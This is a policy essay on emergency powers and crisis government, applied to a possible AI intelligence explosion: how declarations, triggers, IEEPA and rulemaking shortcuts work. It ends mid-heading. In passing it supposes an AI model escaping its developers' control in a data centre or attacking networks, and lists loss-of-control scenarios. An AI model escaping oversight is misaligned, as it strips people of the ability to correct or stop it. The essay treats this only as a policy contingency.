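# Emergency powers and crisis government under rapid AI progress

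## What emergency powers are, and why fast AI progress raises the question

An emergency power is a legal power that a government may use only, or more freely, in a declared or recognised crisis. US law contains many such powers. Those available once a president has declared a national emergency include powers to take over communications facilities or to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, according to Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that makes such powers available, and it may also suspend some ordinary rules or rights. The German government declared one nationwide in the autumn of 1923 and gave executive power to regional military commanders.

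Crisis government is the way of ruling that tends to follow, in which the executive acts first, with shortened procedure, and the other branches review its acts later, if at all. Abraham Lincoln governed this way in the spring of 1861, when he suspended habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge examine the detention) and did not defend the suspension to Congress until July.

All of this can be lawful and well meant, but from outside it can look similar to executive aggrandizement. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo gave that term its current meaning. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) describes elected executives who weaken the checks on their own power one by one, through legal channels, and can present each change as the product of a democratic mandate. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. The assembly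 then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking, and in December 2015 a legislature that Correa's party dominated abolished presidential term limits. Elected leaders now rarely suspend the constitution outright. Bermeo counts five cases in democracies in the 1990s and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Emergency powers are legal too, so a leader who misuses them can also cite a statute or a vote at every step.

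### Speed in exchange for review

The case for emergency powers is that emergencies are sudden, existing law may not cover them, and a two-chamber legislature that has to deliberate cannot always act in time. Goitein describes the US solution as giving the president extra legal leeway until the emergency passes or Congress has time to act. In exchange for speed, the public gives up some of its checks and balances, the powers by which legislatures, courts and other bodies can stop or correct the executive. Many writers on the subject assume that the public must give up nearly all of them, because only the executive has the information and decisiveness that a crisis requires. *The Bound Executive* (2021) tests that assumption with evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic.

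Republican Rome had one of the oldest systems of emergency powers. Two consuls shared supreme command for a year, and each could veto the other. This guarded against a new king but could also cause deadlock. In extreme danger, a consul therefore named a dictator, who held supreme civil and military command. Colleagues could not veto his decisions, nor could citizens appeal against them to the people. Roman annals record 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, twelve of them during Hannibal's years in Italy. Admirers from Machiavelli onwards have credited the office's success to two legal limits: a short term, which later writers put at six months, and a duty to preserve the constitution without altering it.

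Roman dictators were less strictly limited than that account suggests. In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal theorist Lukas van den Berge draws on work by the historian Marc de Wilde, who found that six of the 94 recorded dictators served well beyond six months and that no surviving source treats this as a scandal. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar identified seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. Van den Berge concludes that custom, above all the duty of public good faith (*fides publica*), restrained dictators more than law did. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, Lazar argues more generally that formal law is only one of several ways to constrain power in a crisis. Still, the great majority of dictators kept roughly to the short term, and the sources report no abuse before the first century BC, though those for the early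 centuries mix record with legend. The abuses began when men who wanted the office could dictate their own appointment. Lucius Cornelius Sulla had himself made dictator in 82 BC, during a civil war, and Julius Caesar later took the title permanently.

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution let the president respond to a serious threat to public safety and order with whatever measures would restore them. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, immediately and revoke the measures if it demanded this. *Executives in Crisis* (Johnson 2020), a comparison of emergency powers in four countries, shows that these checks were weak. The text did not define a serious threat. The Reichstag did not have to approve measures, so its members could keep quiet and leave unpopular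 choices to the executive. German courts accepted the government's account of the facts and would not ask whether a measure was necessary. This was a strong form of judicial deference, the practice of accepting the executive's judgment instead of testing it fully.

For some years Article 48 worked as its drafters intended, at least against the left. The government could seldom use it against right-wing rebels because the army sympathised with them. Its use widened in 1923, when the mark fell in eight months from about 8,000 to the dollar to about a million, and a divided coalition could not agree on a remedy. Gustav Stresemann's cabinet issued about a dozen economic decrees under the article. It then sought a firmer legal basis and obtained an enabling act, a law by which the Reichstag delegated lawmaking to the cabinet. The act had a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the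 legislature renews it. It was to expire by 31 March 1924, or earlier if the parties in government changed. They changed within weeks, and the act lapsed. A second act let the next cabinet issue decrees until 15 February 1924, but required it to discuss each one beforehand with committees of both chambers. The political scientist Frederick Watkins, writing in 1939, considered the episode a typical illustration of the benefits of emergency legislation.

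The depression that began in 1929 brought the same tools back without the conditions that had made them safe. No stable majority existed in the Reichstag, and cabinets came to depend on the president's signature. The figures that Johnson takes from the historian Eberhard Kolb trace the change:

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 42 | 34 | 44 |
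| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 66 |

The Reichstag still had the right to revoke decrees, but when it did so in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decrees again. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he could follow precedent. His own enabling act let the cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Johnson regards the act as formally legal, although by the day of the vote the police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The act was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet took office. On paper these limits closely resemble Stresemann's, but parliament could no longer take the power back as it could have in 1923, because by the summer of 1933 only one party was legal.

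### Powers in a constitution and powers in a statute

Article 48 is an example of what Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) call the constitutional model of emergency powers in *The Law of the Exception*. In this model, the constitution specifies who may declare an emergency, which powers follow and which rights the government may suspend. France's Article 16 and the emergency provisions of India's constitution also work this way. In their legislative model, the legislature delegates special powers to the executive through ordinary statutes, and the constitution stays in force throughout. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had for decades mostly used statutes instead of their constitutional emergency clauses.

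The United States follows the legislative model. Its Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, though modern presidents have increasingly claimed implied ones. The main framework is the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how presidents declare, renew and end national emergencies. By Goitein's count, a declaration under the act makes available powers in 137 statutory provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. One of the statutes it makes available is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block or regulate transactions with a foreign element. Some statutes need no declaration, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president fund production, demand information from industry and require companies to put government orders first.

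Both models can fail, but in different ways. A constitutional clause can allow a government to suspend rights wholesale, as in Germany. A statute cannot lawfully do that, but it is part of ordinary law, and a government may keep using it long after people have forgotten the crisis behind it. Johnson classifies systems by whether the constitution grants emergency powers explicitly or by implication, and judges the US approach harder to exploit for staying in office, provided that presidents respect unwritten limits. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because Johnson chose Weimar Germany, France and India as cases where emergency clauses had let a dictatorial regime take hold, at least for a time. That selection cannot show how often such clauses do harm.

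### Decades of progress in years

Lawmakers wrote most of these powers with wars, uprisings and currency collapses in mind. Fast AI progress could bring a different kind of emergency. In an intelligence explosion, AI does AI research and so sharply speeds up its own progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this would speed up technological progress more broadly and could fit a century of it into a decade.

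Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. For AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow AI to do 25 times as much work each year as the year before. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research, but once AI effort roughly equals human effort, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate. Progress grows more slowly than effort, because new ideas get harder to find and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century's worth of progress in a decade would need about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end, and their conservative scenario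 yields about ten million times as much.

That margin has to cover practical limits on research. Drug trials take time however well they are designed, and laboratories need equipment and staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than particle physics. They see a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research will sustain its own acceleration, though their conservative scenario doesn't assume this. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down.

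To show what this would mean for governments, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Human thinking, elections and legislative sessions would not speed up with the technology, so the effect would be the same as if the century ran at its ordinary pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

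Informed people disagree about how soon this might come. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

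### Ordinary procedure at ten times the speed

A rough calculation shows why either forecast should interest lawmakers. The durations below are round, illustrative figures, since real cases vary widely. The tenfold speed is also an assumption, which applies the century-in-a-decade ratio to AI. Notice and comment is the usual US procedure for making a regulation, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule.

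| Procedure | Illustrative duration | AI progress meanwhile, at normal speed | AI progress meanwhile, at tenfold speed (assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major notice-and-comment rule | 2 years | 2 years' worth | 20 years' worth |
| Ordinary statute | 1 year | 1 year's worth | 10 years' worth |
| Appeal in a federal court | 9 months | 9 months' worth | 7.5 years' worth |

At tenfold speed, a rule that takes two years and then spends nine months on appeal would become final after more than 27 years' worth of progress. Rulemaking struggles to keep up even at normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best models went from little better than guessing to beating human experts on a test of doctoral-level science questions in 18 months, less time than the rule takes. At tenfold speed, the same advance would take about 55 days. US agencies commonly give the public 60 days to comment on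 a major draft, so the draft could be out of date before the comment period ended.

Institutions can act faster than the table suggests. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and courts can rule on urgent motions within days. Officials could also use AI to draft rules or sort comments. But a vote in three days leaves little time for hearings or reconsideration, and officials would still need time to consider an AI's advice. Some of the gap would remain, and so would the temptation to let the executive act alone. Whether speed can justify doing so is a separate question.

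A government in such a crisis faces its tasks in a rough order. Someone first has to decide that there is an emergency. Officials then choose which ordinary procedures to skip, and they turn to private companies for knowledge and capacity the state lacks. If cooperation fails, they may force a company to comply, seize it, rescue it, or order its AI models offline, as the US government did in 2026. Courts then hear challenges to these measures, while the legislature tries to keep control through deadlines and oversight bodies. Someone also has to notice if the response is turning into a seizure of power. Eventually the emergency has to end, and throughout it the government needs the public to trust it enough to comply.

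## Deciding that there is an emergency, and who may declare it

In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that AI is a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Sanders was asking Congress to pass a bill that would ban superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) and pause work on other advanced systems until safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). No vote followed. The bill had sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and Sanders planned to bring it back in January, when Democrats would control both chambers.

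A single senator cannot declare an emergency, but Congress can by passing a law. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018), which the centre updates periodically, lists 13 powers that require a declaration by Congress and 137 that a president can use after declaring an emergency alone. An earlier Brennan Center count put the second figure at 123.

### From proclamation to yearly renewal

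A president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation or an executive order. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President*, the president must send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The declaration confers no power by itself. The president must also specify which statutes the government will use, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) explains, and each statute has its own terms.

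Two declarations with the same legal form can do very different things. George W. Bush's proclamation of 14 September 2001 named nine sections of law on the armed forces and the Coast Guard, including one that lets the president call up reservists. Donald Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of 13 March 2020 let the health secretary waive certain rules of public health insurance and medical privacy. Both presidents backdated their emergencies, Bush by three days and Trump by almost two weeks.

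Under the U.S. Code, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the 90 days before. The notice can be very short. Joe Biden's notice of September 2024 gave one reason for extending the 2001 emergency, which was that the terrorist threat continued. Including this one, four presidents had signed 23 notices extending that emergency. Congress can end an emergency earlier by joint resolution, but the president may veto the resolution.

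For example, on 26 August 2026 Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an order on the high-voltage grid published in the Federal Register. Citing IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act, it finds, in the exact words of IEEPA's test, that foreign-made grid equipment poses a threat, and declares an emergency on that basis. It bans transactions in such equipment where the energy secretary determines that the supplier has ties to certain foreign countries and that the deal carries an undue or unacceptable risk. The secretary may also require utilities to disconnect or replace equipment they installed before the order, after considering the effect on reliability. Rules are due within 120 days, and the secretary must report to Congress.

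The order cites no attack or blackout. Its finding of an emergency rests on what might happen. *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) highlights, for example, possible "digital backdoors" in the equipment. Trump had already declared an emergency over the same equipment in May 2020, and the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2026 order as a significant expansion of that one. The order states that the danger has grown, partly because AI and data centres have made the country more dependent on electricity. A president could declare an emergency over AI itself in the same way, without waiting for a disaster.

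### Why the act has no definition of emergency

The National Emergencies Act does not define a national emergency, and Congress left the definition out on purpose. The House version of the bill would have required the president to find a proclamation essential to defending the Constitution and to the "common defense, safety, or well-being" of the country. A Senate committee cut this requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019). The committee thought the wording was too broad and unclear, and feared that presidents could read it as a new grant of authority to declare emergencies. It wanted to add safeguards to powers that other statutes already conferred. It was more worried about how long emergencies lasted than about what had started them. Franklin Roosevelt's emergency over the 1933 banking crisis,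 for example, was still in force in 1974.

There are no checks on when a US president can declare an emergency, according to *The Sweeping Presidential Powers Allowed by National Emergencies*, an analysis by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability. That is broadly right, but some of the statutes that a declaration activates have their own conditions. For example, one that allows military construction applies only when the emergency requires the use of the armed forces. Many others apply in any national emergency the president declares.

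For decades presidents held back anyway. Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on IEEPA, all of which followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund, and said, "I didn't need to do this." Biden ended that emergency on taking office and called it unwarranted. He then tried to use an emergency power to forgive student debt, after Congress had not passed a law to do so, and the Supreme Court blocked the plan. Trump declared nine new emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with Biden's eleven in four years. Goitein works for an organisation that seeks tighter limits on emergency powers, but the dates and counts do not depend on that view.

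A court that needed to define "emergency" might turn to a dictionary. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on Merriam-Webster, defines it as a sudden, unforeseen set of circumstances that endangers the nation and requires prompt action to avert disaster. AI would fit this definition awkwardly because forecasters have discussed an intelligence explosion for years, so a government could hardly call one unforeseen. A particular accident or attack along the way might still qualify as unforeseen.

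### IEEPA's test and what it leaves out

Most existing US emergencies are based on IEEPA. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president may use it only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president must also declare a national emergency over that particular threat.

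Presidents have interpreted the words "unusual and extraordinary" broadly. Trump applied them in 2025 to trade imbalances that had lasted for decades. For an AI emergency, the requirement of a foreign source is the harder condition. A president could easily meet it if a foreign government stole an American model or if a foreign model began attacking American networks. If an American company's model escaped its developers' control in an American data centre, the president would have to argue that a substantial part of the threat came from abroad.

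The president also may not use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, compact disks and news feeds. The exclusion does not protect certain exports that US law already controls on other grounds. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exclusion when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

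A dispute over AI could depend on whether IEEPA's exclusion for information covers a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Weights look like information because they are a file that anyone can copy, and many developers publish theirs. But unlike a film, weights can be run on a computer to write software or plan an attack. If the exclusion covers them, a president would need a statute other than IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading a dangerous foreign model.

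That statute could be one that needs no declaration, such as the Defense Production Act, so an American AI emergency could begin without anyone formally declaring it. In September 2026 Trump said that this act and other existing laws already gave the government enough power over AI, as Phillips reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026). Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models.

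### Tighter triggers in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency, which the American act does not. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare counts only if it involves death, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy.

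Ministers can then make emergency regulations only if the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and if the regulations are necessary and urgently needed to prevent or limit its effects. As part of showing urgency, they must show that existing law would be too slow or too weak. Parliament must approve the regulations within days. These conditions may be strict enough to deter governments from using the power. For COVID-19, ministers used public health law and a new statute instead.

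The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, divides crisis response into stages. Contingency planning is continuous. The Council, which represents the member governments, can activate a vigilance mode on a proposal from the European Commission if a threat could grow into an emergency within six months. Authorities then monitor the supply of critical goods. The Council can activate an emergency mode once a crisis severely disrupts free movement or indispensable supply chains. The Commission can then seek information from companies and ask them to prioritize certain orders. Each activation lasts at most six months, though the Council can extend it.

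The stages let a government respond to a warning without taking its strongest powers. But the regulation is a narrow model for AI. It protects the movement of goods, services and people, and it excludes semiconductors, which have a separate EU law.

### How constitutions allot the decision

About nine in ten constitutions worldwide contain emergency provisions. They differ in who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, which events qualify, and what the executive may then do, such as suspend rights, censor the press or dissolve parliament. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes it easier for them to do so.

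Their later study, *Emergencies* (2022), found, contrary to their expectations, that among natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt considered several explanations and thought it most plausible that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power.

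The study cannot prove that strong emergency clauses cause deaths, because countries with weak administrations may be both more likely to write such clauses and worse at coping with floods and earthquakes. The results also apply poorly to the United States, whose emergency powers are in statutes. But they are evidence against the common assumption that giving the executive more discretion at least saves lives.

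### What could trigger an AI emergency

A government could declare an AI emergency on the basis of a capability threshold, an incident or economic damage such as job losses. The table applies the four laws to an example of each. The entries are plausible readings of the legal texts, but a court might read them differently.

| Event | National Emergencies Act | IEEPA | UK act | EU act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
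| A domestic model passes a test for dangerous capability, with no harm yet | President may declare | Doubtful without a foreign source | Only if serious damage is about to occur | Vigilance mode at most |
| AI-run attacks from abroad shut down power supplies | President may declare | Fits | Fits | Emergency mode if supply chains or movement break down |
| AI displaces millions of workers within a year | President may declare | Doubtful if the cause is domestic | Poor fit, since the list omits unemployment | Poor fit |

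Job losses are the weakest ground for emergency powers, even though Sanders cited the possible loss of "many millions of jobs". The US precedents include economic crises, but the bank runs of 1933 developed within days. Unemployment usually builds over months, which gives a legislature time to pass a law.

An incident gives clearer evidence of an emergency than a capability threshold does, but it may come too late if the harm spreads quickly. A threshold gives earlier warning but is more open to dispute. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. AI developers have published thresholds for their own models, but these differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

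Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare for crises without having to predict which one will come. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues start with 28 varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. They then list 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects.

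In a pilot, the team rated 13 capabilities and judged that a government could improvise only one of them. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of the 12. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might adopt. But the team judged that mobilising institutions would decide the outcome in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed models.

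These numbers are only illustrative. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and used no outside raters. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not specify triggers, so a president cannot use it to decide when to declare an emergency. It does highlight a limit of declarations. Within an afternoon, a president can declare an emergency and gain the legal power to shut down a model, but not the staff and technical access needed to do it. Governments can put both in place before they agree on a threshold.

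### Weighing the threat against abuse

A simple rule can organise the decision to use an emergency power. Act when

p × L > C + q × A

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, and L is the loss that acting would prevent if the threat is real. C is the cost of acting, q is the probability that officials abuse the power, and A is the damage from abuse. Abuse includes using the power against critics or keeping it after the danger has passed.

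Suppose a president is considering an order that would take a widely used AI model offline for 90 days. All figures are invented. There is a 2 percent chance that the model would otherwise cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the order has an expected benefit of $20 billion. It would also cause $12 billion in lost business. The order would give officials broad discretion over other AI companies, with a 5 percent chance of abuse that would cost $300 billion. A narrower order would cover only the one model, expire automatically and allow an independent body to review it, reducing the chance of abuse to 1 percent.

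| Order | Expected benefit | Cost of acting | Expected cost of abuse | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, abuse left out | $20bn | $12bn | not counted | +$8bn |
| Broad, abuse counted | $20bn | $12bn | $15bn | −$7bn |
| Narrow, abuse counted | $20bn | $12bn | $3bn | +$5bn |

If the calculation leaves out abuse, the broad order passes instead of failing, and the president needs only a 1.2 percent chance of disaster to justify it, rather than 2.7 percent. With abuse counted, the narrow order still passes at any chance above 1.5 percent.

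Estimates of p for advanced AI may vary far more than that. At 0.2 percent neither order is justified, and at 20 percent both are, so the abuse term matters most when the danger is uncertain but not remote. Some people would avoid the calculation by treating the possible loss as almost unlimited. Sanders told the Senate, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). That principle would count both for and against emergency powers, because if L includes human extinction, then A should include a government that uses advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove, which might also be permanent.

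Who applies the rule also matters, because a president suffers little from the abuse of emergency powers and may gain from it. The person who can declare an emergency therefore has the strongest reason to leave the harm from abuse out of the calculation. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He thought the framers of the Constitution suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies." Requiring a second body to approve the declaration gives a say to people who do not gain the power and may be harmed by its abuse.

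Finally, an emergency order should be compared with what the government could do by ordinary means, because doing nothing is rarely the only alternative. Suppose Congress could pass the same shutdown in three weeks, with little risk of abuse, and still prevent 80 percent of the expected loss. The business cost would be about the same either way, so acting at once would gain only $4 billion. That is slightly more than the $3 billion abuse risk of the narrow order, but far less than the $15 billion risk of the broad one. If AI moved so fast that a three-week delay forfeited the whole benefit, acting at once would gain $8 billion (the full benefit less the business cost), which would still be too little to justify the broad order.

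## Skipping ordinary procedure: emergency rules, authorizations and waivers

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires US agencies to make binding rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice that states its legal authority, considers the comments and answers the significant ones, then issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days for a major rule (broadly, one with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year). Amending or repealing a rule takes the same steps. Comments help the agency catch errors and give courts a record for judging the rule.

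In an emergency, officials can issue a rule first and take comments later. They can also authorise a medical product on less evidence than usual, or waive existing requirements.

### The good cause exception

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include this finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), courts consider comment unnecessary only if the agency has no real choice about what the rule contains, or if the rule is too minor to interest the public. The other two grounds overlap, and courts usually accept them only when waiting for comment would endanger health or safety. In 1995, for example,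 an appeals court upheld helicopter safety rules that regulators had issued without prior comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months.

Sometimes announcing a rule in advance would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. ACUS, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, lists this among the recurring reasons for using the exception. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts accepted that advance notice of a price freeze could set off a rush to raise prices. They later rejected a similar argument about construction projects, because builders plan these long in advance and the agency had no evidence that they could beat the deadline.

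Agencies often use the exception to issue an interim final rule, which is binding on publication but invites comments afterwards. The agency typically promises to respond to the comments in a final version, and the interim rule stays in force until then. Seidenfeld (2023) warns that the final version may be worse than if the agency had asked for comments first. An appeals court observed in 1975 that by the time people comment, the agency has already made the crucial decisions.

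Judges read the exception narrowly and look for specific evidence in the agency's own record. They also distrust an agency that has waited to act. Several courts have held that a delay of six to eight months contradicted the agency's claim of urgency.

In September 2025 the federal trucking regulator, citing public safety, issued an interim final rule that barred most foreign-domiciled drivers from commercial licences. Six weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), two of three appeals judges suspended the rule. The regulator had conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's home country to safety. Its own data showed that these drivers held about 5 percent of licences but accounted for about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes. The dissenting judge accepted the regulator's separate argument that advance notice would bring a surge of applications. The number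 of licences issued had nearly doubled in the month before an earlier rule took effect.

An agency can also attach unrelated changes to a real emergency. *United Farm Workers v. United States Department of Labor* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, concerned minimum wages for foreign farmworkers. The Labor Department had to publish new rates by the end of 2025, but another department had just ended the survey behind them. The judge accepted this as good cause for choosing a new data source without notice and comment. But the same interim rule changed the formula to lower wages, partly by deducting the value of free housing. The Labor Department cited a labour shortage, but the judge found no adequate evidence of one and held that these changes should have gone through notice and comment. The judge still left the whole rule in force until the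 department wrote a new one, because cancelling it would probably have left the programme without its usual wage floor.

Courts never review some claims of good cause. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used the exception to delay pollution requirements for steel plants, and in December it issued a final version after taking comments. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), the court reasoned that even if the agency had lacked good cause, the court could offer no meaningful remedy once the final rule had been issued. The interim rule had delayed the requirements for five months by the time the final version came out, and no court decided whether the claimed urgency was real. The Supreme Court had made this approach safer for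 agencies in 2020, when it accepted comments on an interim rule as an adequate basis for the final one.

### How often agencies skip comment

Agencies often skip public comment even without a crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules published from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. GAO examined 123 of these major rules. Agencies had asked for comments afterwards on 77 of them, but for 26 of the 77 they neither responded nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26, which defined a pre-existing condition under the 2010 health care law, had drawn 4,627 comments. GAO considered the lack of response a missed opportunity, since agencies that did respond often improved their rules.

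A second study, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), covers January 2013 to January 2025. Before the pandemic, agencies issued between three and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal, either as interim rules or as direct final rules, which take effect only if nobody objects. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, but the number had returned to its earlier range by 2023, so heavy use in a crisis need not continue afterwards. Of the 116 interim rules in the study, 64 never received a final version, though some, such as rules for pandemic loan schemes that have since closed, may not have needed one. Only a third of the interim rules on COVID-19 gave information on costs and benefits, compared with 93 percent of those issued before the emergency.

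The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, found that six science agencies skipped public comment for 182 of roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of Trump's second term. That share, about 30 percent, is lower than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, although the two sets of figures cover different agencies.

The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, a presidential memorandum of 9 April 2025, told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without public comment where the "good cause" exception allowed it, and argued that keeping such rules was plainly against the public interest. This lets an agency decide that a rule is illegal and then use its own opinion as the reason not to consult the public. A court had rejected that reasoning in 1982, holding that whether a rule is defective is a question worth public comment. The Harvard Environmental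 & Energy Law Program found that few agencies had relied on the theory. But the Energy Department repealed a limit on water flow in shower heads a week after Trump ordered it to, and gave no explanation except the order.

Officials also stretched other exceptions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* reports that in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that efforts to control the border and immigration fell under an exemption from public comment. When the government claimed the foreign affairs exemption for a 2026 rule on deportation appeals, a federal court said this reading would cover almost any immigration rule. The government has appealed. Administrations of both parties have used shortcuts. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against a direct final rule that the Biden administration had issued on gas stoves and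 other cooking appliances, and accused it of trying to dodge a controversy. An agency can also avoid making a rule at all, as the Commerce Department did when it acted on AI by letter in 2026.

### Emergency use authorization

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only if well-controlled trials provide substantial evidence that it works. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one, on weaker evidence.

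An emergency authorization begins with a finding that an emergency exists or could well arise. The health secretary can make this finding for a public health emergency, the defence secretary for a military emergency, and the homeland security secretary for certain attacks. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. For COVID-19, health secretary Alex Azar made the finding on 4 February 2020 and issued the declaration for drugs and vaccines on 27 March. These steps are legally separate from the president's declaration under the National Emergencies Act.

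The FDA then judges each product separately. It must conclude that:

- the disease or other threat is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective";
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

Laboratory results and case reports can be enough to meet the second condition, though the FDA must consider trial data if they exist. The balance of benefit and risk also depends on the patient, since a dying patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person should refuse.

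The FDA can restrict who receives the product and who may give it, and can require companies to report side effects. It also sets conditions so that patients learn the product is unapproved and that they may refuse it. It must publish a notice of each authorization, with its reasons, in the Federal Register. The FDA can revoke an authorization if the conditions no longer hold, or if public health or safety requires it. Otherwise the authorization lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration. Until Congress removed the limit in 2013, a declaration expired after a year unless the secretary renewed it.

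### Hydroxychloroquine and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

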